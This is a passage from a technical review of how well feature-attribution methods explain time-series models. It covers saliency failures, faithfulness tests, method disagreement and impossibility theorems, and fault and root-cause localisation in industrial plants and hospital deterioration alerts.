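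Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (2023), tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the activity inside a network with its activity for a reference input), KernelSHAP and LIME. All four methods failed systematically when the class depended on a dominant frequency or a trend instead of a particular stretch of the series.

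Their longer study, *What about the Latent Space?*, used artificial series made by adding waves together. The class depended on a short shape in some series and on the main wave's frequency, timing or height in others. One convolutional network classified 96% of series correctly by frequency, so it had learned the pattern, but the explanations didn't reveal it. The researchers' classifiers reached 98–99.9% accuracy on vibration recordings of real bearings, so a highly accurate fault detector can still lack a usable explanation.

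Separate evidence indicates that bearing models rely on frequency. *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* examined networks whose input showed the strength of each frequency over time. Removing the timing information made little difference, because the networks had learned the average strength of each frequency.

Some of these failures lie in how the explanation is presented. The scores over time for the hand-built network that Kechris and colleagues studied may have been faithful, but nobody could have recognized the frequency from them. Their method can score frequencies, trend and seasonal components, or the individual sources mixed together in the signal, but the user still has to choose which of these to look at.

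A chart of scores over time or over frequency may not be enough on its own. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) uses the uncertainty principle, which states that a signal confined to a brief moment must spread over many frequencies. If a model's time scores are concentrated in a short stretch and its frequency scores in a narrow band, the two sets can't describe the same feature. The model is probably using both a brief event and a rhythm, and either chart alone would leave one out. According to the paper, methods with a baseline may also favor the strongest frequencies. A motor's loud hum could then score higher than the faint knock of a bearing.

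*What about the Latent Space?* suggests trying several methods, using counterfactual examples if the charts are unreadable, or calculating features such as frequencies before training. The last option ties each score to something an engineer can recognize, but it requires knowing in advance which features might matter.

### How far to trust the tests

In *Perturbation Effect* (2022), Simic, Sabol and Veas warned that the most common removal test is misleading for time series. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues measured how badly the test can conflict with known answers. They made series of 150 readings and planted one pattern in each, such as a pulse, wave or trend, which was stronger or longer in one class than in the other. They trained two types of neural network to tell the classes apart and explained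 the results with gradients, integrated gradients and a method that replaces readings.

Each explanation received two scores, one for how well it located the planted pattern and one for removal. The removal score compares the network's confidence after the lowest-scored readings are removed with its confidence after the highest-scored ones are removed. The explanations located the pattern better for the stronger or longer class in seven of eight datasets, but the removal score was better for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

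For example, integrated gradients located strong waves better than weak ones, scoring 0.26 compared with 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its removal score was lower for strong waves (−0.07) than for weak ones (0.55). The negative score means that removing the readings it ranked least important did slightly more damage than removing those it ranked most important.

These results don't prove that the removal score is the faulty measure. As Baer and colleagues acknowledge, a network might recognize a raised stretch from its edges alone. An explanation that marked only the edges would then be faithful, even though it missed most of the planted pattern. The results are still a warning for failure prediction, where most windows come from healthy machines and a method could score well on average while explaining the rare failures badly.

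Two removal tests can also give contradictory results. Islam and Fox removed the highest-scored readings in one test and kept only those readings in another. When they explained a Transformer's electricity forecasts, integrated gradients ranked first of eleven methods in the first test and last in the second.

Results also vary between datasets. Li and colleagues' tests of NVExplain included attention, the weights a Transformer gives to its inputs, which some developers use as an explanation. Attention passed for 54% of horizons on weather data, where it beat integrated gradients, but for 13% on exchange rates, where random scores passed more often. The test divides the change in the forecast by the size of the forecast, so a trivial change can look large when the forecast is close to zero.

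*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a more demanding measure called infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced. It uses the attribution to predict how far the output will move when the readings change, and compares this with the actual movement:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

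Here $\phi$ holds the scores, $I$ is a random change to the readings $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many such changes. Take the earlier pump model with a risk of $10+20v+10t$ percent, where vibration $v$ and temperature $t$ are both two standard deviations above average. Scores of 20 and 10 predict every change in risk exactly, so their infidelity is zero. The Shapley values, measured from the average, are 40 and 20. If vibration falls by one standard deviation, they predict a drop of 40 points instead of 20, so their infidelity is high. They are still correct as contributions, and dividing each by two would bring their infidelity to zero. Infidelity is useful only for scores expressed per unit of change in a reading, and it still depends on choosing realistic changes.

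Strong signals may also receive high scores regardless of what they mean. *Feature salience -- not task-informativeness -- drives machine learning model explanations* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) found this in images. If the same is true of sensor data, a large but harmless spike in vibration could dominate an explanation.

### The disagreement problem

The disagreement problem arises when different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Nearly all thought the scores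 weren't comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement between explanations. For a pump alarm, SHAP might rank vibration, temperature and flow highest, in that order, while LIME ranks temperature, vibration and current. The methods share two of their top three sensors, so their feature agreement is 67%. No sensor has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is zero. The other measures compare the signs of the scores, the signs and positions together, and the order of sensors that the user selects.

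When Krishna and colleagues surveyed data scientists about conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they said they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favorite method, or didn't know what to do. The right step is often to ask what each method measures. In the earlier example of two pumps in a row, integrated gradients and Shapley values disagreed even though both were calculated correctly from their definitions.

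*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) reports that even a single method's explanations can conflict across overlapping windows. For example, if a pump model updates every minute using the last 60 one-minute readings, each update reuses 59 readings from the one before, but an engineer could still see the highlighted sensor change.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This could spare engineers some confusion, but agreement isn't evidence that the explanations describe the model faithfully. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods meeting the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar scores, so they may agree because they share assumptions, including any mistaken ones.

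Some disagreement between explanations of successive versions of a model is unavoidable. Suppose a plant retrains its model every month, and the model happens to use thermometer A in May and the identical thermometer B in June. A faithful ranking of the sensors must put A ahead of B in May and B ahead of A in June. A stable ranking must therefore be wrong in one of the months, unless it declares a tie, which leaves it incomplete.

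*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a general, computer-checked proof of this for inputs that carry overlapping information. It recommends averaging the scores over many trained models, which makes them more stable but leaves the overlapping inputs unranked against each other. The average may also fail to describe the model that raised a particular alarm.

### The impossibility theorem

Even exact scores can't answer some of the questions that people use them for. The table shows two models that forecast a pump's failure risk from its vibration:

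| Vibration | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/s (baseline) | 10% | 10% |
| 4 mm/s | 30% | 50% |
| 5 mm/s (today) | 40% | 40% |
| 6 mm/s | 50% | 30% |

In both models, vibration accounts for the whole difference between 10% and 40%, so its score is 30 percentage points. But reducing the vibration to 4 mm/s would lower the risk in model A and raise it in model B. An engineer who has only the score can't tell which will happen.

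Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.
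- **A distant baseline:** the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, such as 1 mm/s when the question concerns 4 to 6 mm/s.
- **Flexible models:** whatever a model does inside that range, it can follow straight lines with bends outside it. Ordinary neural networks can do this.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions. The user wants to distinguish between two possible behaviors near today's reading, such as rising risk and falling risk. The theorem states that for any rule based on the scores,

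$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right about each of the two behaviors. A coin toss achieves 50% for both. The rule "a positive score means that risk rises with vibration" is always right about model A and always wrong about model B, so it does no better overall. The proof constructs pairs of models like these, which have the same score but opposite behavior near today's reading.

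Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since real models might be easier to explain than those in the proof. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then changed inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores indicated which way the output would move, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the data were time series, so the size of the problem for sensor models is uncertain.

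The score of 30 points still correctly measures how much of the difference from the baseline comes from vibration, though that is a different question. Attributions also work well for linear models, and gradients reliably describe the effect of sufficiently small changes.

Extra knowledge about the model helps too. If developers force the risk to rise with vibration, model B can't occur, but then the engineer knows the direction without an attribution. Scoring groups of inputs is another option. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, but that scores for groups can succeed. This supports merging related sensor readings, although the groups have to suit the model.

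Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether a vibration of 4 mm/s would lower the forecast, an engineer can enter 4 mm/s. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs. The check detects such sensitivity over 90% of the time when it is present, with no false alarms. At the speed of the electricity forecasts described earlier, this would take about two seconds. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so checking every combination of readings in a long window is impractical. The engineer also has to choose changes that could really happen, since the model's response to an open valve with no flow may be meaningless.

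## Industrial failure prediction: does the explanation find the faulty part?

Engineers used explanations to look for faults long before SHAP existed. Since the early 1990s, factories have monitored processes with statistical models of normal operation. When such a model raises an alarm, a contribution plot shows how much each sensor contributed to it. These plots can attribute the alarm to sensors that have nothing wrong with them, and newer methods have the same problem.

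### Contribution plots and smearing

The standard statistical model is principal component analysis. A plant may have hundreds of sensors, but many of them rise and fall together, so a few patterns account for most of the normal variation. For each new set of readings $x$, the software finds the closest set $\hat x$ that fits these patterns and measures the distance between them:

$$\text{SPE}=\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

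An alarm goes off when this squared prediction error passes a limit. The error is a sum with one term per sensor, and the simplest contribution plot is a bar chart of those terms. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, say the method is popular because it is easy to set up and needs no records of past faults.

Suppose two sensors normally move together, and both should currently read 0, their average. The first develops a fault and reads 2, giving readings of (2, 0). The closest point with equal readings is (1, 1), which leaves a residual of (1, −1). The squared prediction error is 2, and each sensor contributes 1. The plot therefore attributes the fault equally to both sensors, although the second is fine, an effect engineers call smearing.

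No calculation based on these two readings alone can identify the faulty sensor. If the plant were running harder than usual, both sensors should read 2, and a second sensor that read 2 too low would also produce (2, 0).

With more sensors, the plot can even rank a healthy sensor above the faulty one. *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) proved that this can happen however large the fault is. For example, suppose three readings normally satisfy $2x_1+2x_2+x_3=0$. All three should be zero, but the third sensor reads 9. The residual is (2, 2, 1), and squaring each entry gives contributions of 4, 4 and 1, so the faulty sensor has the smallest. Doubling the fault would multiply all three contributions by four and leave their order unchanged.

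Alcala and Qin's alternative measures how much of the squared error would disappear if the software corrected only one sensor's reading. If one sensor is faulty and the rest are at their averages, a healthy sensor can score as high as the faulty one, but no higher. In the two-sensor example, lowering the first reading to 0 or raising the second to 2 would remove the whole error, so both sensors score 2. In the three-sensor example, all three score 9.

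The new scores still helped in a simulation with six sensors that included noise and normal variation. They identified the right sensor for 91% of the faults that the squared prediction error detected, compared with 78% for the traditional contributions.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues then simulated two sensors failing at once. The traditional contributions to the squared error identified the faulty sensors at most 7% of the time. Picking the sensors furthest from their own averages worked better than all three types of contribution plot in the study. The plots had an advantage only when a single sensor had a small fault.

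However, these simulated faults changed only the faulty sensors' readings. When a real pump fails, flow and pressure also change, so the sensor whose reading is furthest from its average may be far from the pump. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend contribution plots only when engineers have a sound physical interpretation of the model's patterns.

### SHAP on aircraft engines and factory vehicles

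Much of the research on remaining useful life uses NASA's C-MAPSS data, which come from simulated turbofan engines running until they fail. Researchers have used these data to compare SHAP with three measures that engineers apply to sensors before training a model:

- **Monotonicity** is how consistently a channel rises or falls. It is the number of upward steps minus the number of downward steps, ignoring the sign, divided by the total number of steps. A series of 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 has three upward steps and one downward step, so it scores 0.5.
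- **Trendability** is how closely a channel follows a straight line over time.
- **Prognosability** is how similar a channel's readings are at the moment of failure from one engine to the next, relative to how much they changed over each engine's life.

The researchers trained two models made of decision trees on 208 engines and explained their forecasts for another 52. For the more accurate model, the SHAP ranking of sensors had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking from the three measures. The two rankings disagreed most about the bypass ratio, which compares the air flowing around the engine's core with the air flowing through it. SHAP ranked it first, although its value at failure varied widely between engines.

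SHAP also showed which inputs raised or lowered a single forecast, which the other measures couldn't do. For one engine close to failure, the bypass ratio raised the predicted remaining life, while the core speed, a pressure and a temperature lowered it. An engineer who saw this would know that the forecast rested on conflicting evidence.

The study tested whether the model relies on sensors that track wear, not whether the explanation identifies the worn part. The temperature behind the turbine tends to rise as an engine loses efficiency, whichever component is responsible. Since the faults were simulated, the study could have compared each explanation with the component the simulator had damaged, but it didn't.

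They also expect that, if the bypass ratio were missing, its importance would shift to correlated channels such as compressor outlet pressure. They find this reassuring because it suggests that the model has learned a physical pattern of wear and not a quirk of one sensor. But the order in which these sensors rank matters to a mechanic, because they measure different parts of the engine.

*Trustworthy Equipment Monitoring via Cascaded Anomaly Detection and Saliency-Guided Inspection* (Kang, 2026) studied transport equipment in semiconductor and car factories. A random forest sorted 20-second windows of data from eight sensors into four states, from normal to danger. SHAP ranked temperature as the most important channel, followed by airborne particles and then electrical current. Kang supports this ranking with expert knowledge that failing equipment heats up and friction produces dust.

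That makes the ranking plausible but doesn't test whether the ranking locates faults. According to Kang, the particles could come from worn motor brushes, damaged insulation or friction, and the ranking can't show which.

Kang's system also has a neural network that highlights regions of a thermal image for technicians to inspect. To test the highlighting, Kang covered the most strongly highlighted 10% of each image. This lowered the network's classification score by 1.55 percentage points, compared with 1.76 for covering random pixels. The results for larger areas were also statistically indistinguishable from those for random pixels, and the average highlighting maps for different equipment states were almost identical.

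The dataset doesn't record where the faults were, so Kang couldn't check the maps directly. Kang still recommends them as an aid to inspection, but these results give a technician little reason to look at the highlighted region first.

### A test with known answers

Testing whether explanations find the right part requires alarms with a known cause. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used cases in which someone had deliberately changed the values of particular sensors or actuators. (An actuator is a part that carries out commands, such as a valve or pump.) They collected 156 of these manipulations:

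| Dataset | System | Manipulations | Size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water-treatment plant in Singapore | 43 | 0.06–36 |
| WADI | Water-distribution system in Singapore | 24 | 0.5–91 |
| Tennessee Eastman | Simulated chemical plant | 89 | 2–5 |

In all three, the rest of the system could respond, so if a false reading made a controller open a valve, the data include the effects.

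Fung and colleagues trained five anomaly detectors. Two treat each channel separately: a linear model that forecasts a channel from its own past, and PASAD, which measures how far a channel has departed from its usual pattern. The other three are neural networks that forecast all channels together from the last 50 time steps and raise an alarm when the total error is too large. One is a convolutional network (CNN), and the other two, a GRU and an LSTM, keep a memory of earlier steps.

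The simplest explanation for an alarm is a list of channels ranked by their own errors, much like a contribution plot. An earlier study had reported that this method located eight out of ten attacks on SWaT, but the dataset contains 32. In the larger test, it did much worse. The table shows how often the manipulated channel was near the top of the list at the moment of detection:

| Detector | First | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
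|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| CNN | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

The first two detectors probably do worst because they ignore the relationships between channels. When the plant reacts to a manipulation, they also treat the reacting channels as abnormal. A neural network can partly account for these reactions because it has learned that a falling tank level usually follows an open valve.

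Fung and colleagues then adapted eight attribution methods to the neural networks and kept the three that performed best in a preliminary test: SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps. Saliency maps are the gradient scores described earlier. LEMNA resembles LIME but approximates the model with several linear formulas combined. SHAP and LEMNA can explain only one output at a time, so the researchers applied them to the channel with the largest error.

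Each method's score was the manipulated channel's average position in the list, divided by the number of channels. A random order would score about 0.5, and lower is better. In a plant with 51 channels, a score of 0.2 means about tenth place.

| Method | CNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the alarm goes off** | | | |
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.141 | 0.171 |
| Saliency map | 0.257 | 0.221 | 0.248 |
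| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.193 | 0.214 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.242 | 0.236 |
| **With a window that starts when the manipulation starts** | | | |
| Raw error | 0.164 | 0.146 | 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.164 | 0.150 | 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.107 |

For every network, all three attribution methods ranked the manipulated channel lower than the raw errors did when the alarm went off, so an operator would have done better using the raw errors alone.

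### Too early or too late

Much of the problem appears to be timing (see the lower half of the table). The CNN detected 103 manipulations, 52 of them within 50 time steps, when its window still contained readings from before the manipulation. It detected another 41 only after 100 steps or more, by which time the effects had often spread through the plant.

In one attack on SWaT, for example, the attacker raised a chemical sensor's reading. The sensor's own error was too small to set off the alarm, but the false reading made the plant shut down reverse osmosis. The GRU raised an alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when many channels were behaving abnormally. A faithful explanation of that alarm could easily consist of channels affected by the shutdown.

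Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window starts with the manipulation. Their figures support this clearly only for LEMNA. SHAP was slightly better than raw errors for two networks and slightly worse for the third, while saliency maps were never better.

During a manipulation, operators also don't know when it started. They could use this timing afterwards by running the explanation on stored data from different moments, which might help with problems that the detector missed. For manipulations that the CNN failed to detect, LEMNA's average position was 0.106, about the same as for detected ones, while the raw errors' average position worsened from 0.164 to 0.334.

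### Valves, sensors and combined scores

Accuracy also depended on the kind of part. With the better timing, LEMNA's average position for the CNN was 0.034 for actuators with continuous settings and 0.085 for sensors, but 0.291 for actuators with separate states, such as a valve that is either open or shut. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because the methods treat such states as ordinary numbers. If the data record a shut valve as 0 and an open one as 1, a method may test the model's forecast for a valve at 0.9, a state that never occurs.

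The difference may be partly due to the datasets, since the open-or-shut valves are in the water systems, while the simulated chemical plant has valves with continuous settings. Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones with every method. This is a problem for maintenance, because a part that wears out slowly causes small deviations at first.

Raw errors worked better for sensors than for actuators, and they were most accurate soon after a manipulation began. Saliency maps and LEMNA were better for continuous actuators and improved with time. Fung and colleagues therefore combined all three into one score for each channel:

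$$s=s_{\text{error}}+\beta\,(s_{\text{saliency}}+s_{\text{LEMNA}})$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 for sensors and higher for actuators. A value of 2.5 for actuators worked well, and the best time to calculate the score was 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The combination outperformed each of its parts at most time steps, and operators the team surveyed thought a list of about this quality would be moderately useful. But the researchers chose the weight using the same anomalies they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be smaller at another plant.

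Results from one plant may not carry over to another. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) used a similar LSTM detector and averaged the scores over the 50 time steps after each alarm. SHAP ranked a manipulated channel first 6% of the time on SWaT, but 71% of the time for single-channel attacks on WADI.

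Their own method, which also scores pairs of channels, reached 7% and 56%. On SWaT attacks that changed several channels at once, it reached 25% and SHAP reached 10%, but the detector had caught only eight of these attacks.

### Why a faithful attribution can name the wrong part

Unfaithful explanations could account for some of these failures, but a perfectly faithful one can also mislead. Suppose a tank leaks, and a controller responds to the falling water level by opening the inlet valve from 40% to 60%, which brings the level back to normal. The valve's position is now the only unusual reading. If the model raises an alarm because of it, a faithful attribution assigns the alarm entirely to the valve's position, and an engineer may replace a valve that was working correctly.

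In this example, no channel measures the leak itself. An attribution can only divide the forecast among the model's inputs, so it can't identify a part that has no sensor. At best, it can highlight a channel close to the fault, and the engineer then has to work out what could have affected that channel.

Even when the faulty part has its own channel, the evidence may appear in other channels. The detector in *GCAD* (2025) learns how channels normally influence each other and looks for changes in that influence. In an attack on SWaT's acid-dosing pumps, the largest changes appeared at two sensors that measure the acid. These changes help detect the attack, but an operator who followed the explanation literally would inspect the sensors before the pumps.

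Two faults that produce the same sensor readings receive the same explanation, however accurate the attribution method, because an attribution depends only on the model and its inputs. To tell the faults apart, an engineer needs more information, such as another measurement or knowledge of how the plant works.

### Causal root-cause analysis

Causal methods are meant to supply some of this knowledge. They use a graph of which channels influence which, and look for a channel whose readings aren't explained by the channels that influence it. Suppose a pump's speed determines the flow, and the flow determines the pressure. If the pump slows down, all three readings fall. But the flow is normal for that speed, and the pressure is normal for that flow. Only the drop in speed is unexplained, so the method identifies the pump as the faulty part.

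AERCA, a 2025 method, learns which channels' past values help forecast other channels, then scores the part of each reading that these relationships don't explain. Two older methods, RCD and CIRCA, look for channels whose relationship to their causes has changed.

In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with two versions of SHAP and their own method. They used two datasets: SWaT, which has 51 channels, and MSDS, which has ten channels from a computer network. The table shows the average share of the true root-cause channels that each method ranked in its top three. The figures for a random order follow from the number of channels.

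| Method | SWaT | MSDS |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6% | 30% |
| KernelSHAP | 6% | 31% |
| RCD (causal) | 0% | 57% |
| CIRCA (causal) | 0% | 86% |
| AERCA (causal) | 29% | 91% |
| ShaTS | 39% | 92% |
| Mishra and colleagues' method | 54% | 95% |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either dataset. The causal methods did well on the computer network, which isn't surprising for RCD and CIRCA because they were designed for failures in online services. On the water plant, RCD and CIRCA never placed a true cause in the top three. AERCA did clearly better there, but ShaTS, which uses no causal model and simply groups readings before calculating Shapley values, did better still.

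The best method isn't causal either. To score a sensor, it finds the three normal windows that most resemble the current one in every other channel. It then replaces the sensor's readings with those from the normal windows and measures how far the anomaly score falls. This avoids impossible combinations of readings, but it doesn't resolve the two-sensor example. Normal windows that match the second sensor's reading of 0 have a first reading of 0, and those that match the first sensor's reading of 2 have a second reading of 2. Either replacement removes the whole error, so both sensors again get the same score.

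Mishra and colleagues also applied their method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. They altered the records of single sensors and groups of related sensors, and report that the method consistently identified the altered ones. This is easier than diagnosing a real fault, because the rest of the furnace doesn't respond when someone edits a record. They also report that the method's results agreed with experts' diagnoses of past anomalies.

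Agreement with experts can be weak evidence, depending on how the researchers obtained it. *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) uses four anomalies from SWaT to support its claim that its method finds root causes. The method's top-ranked cause matched the experts' in three. However, the experts could see the method's scores and treated higher-scoring channels as the primary causes, so their judgments weren't independent.

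Other tests use labels that don't identify causes. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) evaluates its root-cause rankings against experts' annotations of the most anomalous variables. In the leaking tank example, that label would go to the inlet valve. A method that always ranked the most obvious symptom first could do well on such a test.

Causal methods also have difficulty with broken sensors. Suppose the pump is running normally, but its speed sensor reads 2 units too high. Speed and flow are measured from their averages and are normally equal, so the sensors read 2 for speed and 0 for flow. Nothing explains the speed reading of 2. A speed of 2 implies a flow of 2, so the flow reading of 0 is unexplained too. A method that scores unexplained deviations therefore blames both channels equally, as the contribution plot did.

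Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026), in *MATERO-RCA*, criticize existing methods for assuming that a fault always spreads through the plant in the normal way. Their own method considers two possibilities for each suspected channel: either only its recorded values are wrong, or something physical has changed and affected other channels. It then works as follows:

1. Choose a set of suspected channels, $R$, and one of the two possibilities for each, $m$.
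2. Search for replacement readings that would make the plant look normal again. If only the record is wrong, the software may change that channel alone. If the fault is physical, it may also change channels further along the causal graph.
3. Add up what remains abnormal, plus a penalty for each suspected channel.
4. Repeat this for other sets, and keep the one with the lowest total.

The total is

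$$U(R,m)=\min_{\tilde x}\bigl[\Phi_A(\tilde x)+\lambda\,\Phi_C(\tilde x)\bigr]+\gamma|R|$$

where $\tilde x$ holds the replacement readings, $\Phi_A$ measures how far the conditions behind the alarm still are from normal, and $\Phi_C$ measures how far the relationships between channels are. The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of the relationships and of keeping the list of suspects short. For the broken speed sensor, changing its record from 2 to 0 makes everything consistent, so the method can explain the alarm with one faulty channel instead of two.

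Tao and colleagues report that their method outperformed others on simulated and real industrial data. They acknowledge that the readings may not be enough to tell which of the two possibilities is true. The speed and flow readings could be exactly the same if the pump really had sped up and something had blocked the pipe.

The method also needs engineers to supply the causal graph, and it considers only channels with a path to the alarm in that graph. If the engineers leave out a connection, such as a shared cooling line between two pumps, the method may not consider the true cause.

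## Healthcare monitoring: does the explanation find the patient's problem?

Explanations are harder to check in healthcare than in a water plant, where researchers can change a valve's setting and see whether the explanation points to the valve. Researchers can't make patients ill to run the same test, and hospital records rarely state what set off a deterioration. Unlike pump sensor data, the records also include the actions of people who are already looking for the problem. If a model learns from those actions as well as from the patient's body, its explanations partly describe the care.

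### Early warnings with explanations attached

In *Explainable artificial intelligence model to predict acute critical illness*, Lauritsen, Kristensen and colleagues (2020) used records of 163,050 hospital admissions in Denmark. Their system forecasts sepsis (organ failure caused by infection), acute kidney injury and acute lung injury from 6 vital signs and 27 laboratory values, averaged hourly over 24 hours. For sepsis, its AUROC was 0.92 at onset and 0.80 a day earlier.

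The explanations come from deep Taylor decomposition, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Each unit $j$ inside the network divides its share of the output, $R_j$, among the units $i$ that feed it:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{w_{ij}^{+}a_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}^{+}a_i}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}^{+}$ is the weight of its connection to $j$, with negative weights counted as zero. Suppose a unit has 60 points to pass back. It receives +4 from a unit that responds to fast breathing, +2 from one that responds to a fast pulse, and −3 from one that responds to normal blood pressure. Breathing then gets 40 points, pulse gets 20, and blood pressure gets none. Leaving out negative contributions keeps the chart simple, but the clinician can't see which readings counted against the diagnosis.

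Lauritsen and colleagues didn't check the explanations against what was wrong with each patient. For one patient with a 76% forecast risk of sepsis, the most important inputs were fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin, a protein in the blood. A doctor would probably find this reasonable. But the explanations were likely to look sensible because emergency doctors had chosen the 33 inputs, and the developers discussed the results with clinicians throughout to make sure that the models learned some relationships already known in medicine.

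*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores over 362,926 patient encounters on ordinary wards. The machine-learning model eCARTv5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.895. The hand-calculated National Early Warning Score came second with 0.831, so a hospital that insists on a readable score gives up some accuracy.

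In *Explainable deep-learning models to predict diaphragmatic dysfunction and cognitive stress*, Wang, Bai and Jin (2026) studied intensive care patients on ventilators. Their network combines ultrasound videos of the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, with vital signs, ventilator settings and drug doses at five-minute intervals. They calculated SHAP values and pooled them over sliding windows to produce a heatmap of how each channel's contribution changed over time.

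The network predicted a weak diaphragm with an AUROC of 0.902, and one of the highest-ranked inputs was how much the muscle thickens when the patient breathes in. The researchers had defined a weak diaphragm as one that thickens by less than 20% or moves less than 10 mm. Both the input and the outcome came from ultrasound scans shortly before doctors decided whether to stop ventilation, possibly from the same scan. Even if the SHAP ranking is faithful, a doctor may learn little more from it than the definition of the outcome.

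### Checking explanations against the next alarm

In *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) tested explanations against data the hospital had recorded. They published the work in 2024 as *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*.

The data came from adult wards at a hospital in Brisbane, Australia, between January 2016 and January 2018. The hospital's system raises a red flag when certain measurements become dangerous and records which measurement triggered it. The models forecast whether a red flag would occur in the next eight hours. Their inputs were vital signs, summaries of those signs, such as the minimum and slope, and facts such as the patient's age and length of stay.

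Brankovic and colleagues explained boosted trees (decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones) with SHAP, and a neural network with both SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition. The test worked as follows:

1. Take an alert that turned out to be correct.
2. Find the input that the explanation ranks first. Any summary of a vital sign counts as that vital sign, so "minimum oxygen saturation" counts as oxygen saturation.
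3. Find the measurement that triggered the first red flag in the next eight hours. It could be blood pressure, pulse, oxygen saturation, breathing rate, a coma score or a sedation score.
4. Count a match if the two are the same.

Some explanations ranked an administrative feature first, usually length of stay. Such features can never match a red flag, so the researchers also calculated the results without those cases and reported match rates of 75–80%. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

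| Model and method | Matches among all correct alerts | Alerts with an administrative feature first | Matches among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

The boosted trees' poor result comes almost entirely from administrative features. When the explanation ranked a vital sign first, all three combinations did about equally well. But a nurse can't ignore the other cases, because more than a third of the boosted trees' correct alerts would come with an explanation such as "length of stay", which gives no idea of what to examine.

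The 75–80% is also hard to judge because Brankovic and colleagues compared the methods only with each other, not with a simple rule. If most red flags on these wards were for low oxygen, always guessing "oxygen" would do well too.

They also measured how often the methods agreed about the same patient. All the methods ranked the same feature first in 84% of cases, but they had the same top two, in either order, in 20% and the same top three in less than 3%. Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, oxygen saturation and its minimum count as different features, but a doctor would respond to both in the same way.

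The 84% agreement is hard to reconcile with the table. If the boosted trees' explanations put an administrative feature first in 37% of alerts and deep Taylor did so in 2.7%, the two must have disagreed about the top feature in at least 34% of alerts. The figures may cover different sets of patients, since each model has its own correct alerts. Agreement also fell slightly, to 82%, when the researchers grouped features by vital sign, although grouping should never lower it. The low agreement on the top three features fits better with the other results.

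A companion paper by Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*, gives several reasons for such disagreements. Vital signs, like a pump's channels, carry overlapping information, so models may rely on different ones. Records also have gaps and errors, and training minimizes only the forecast error, so it does not favor the medically relevant input.

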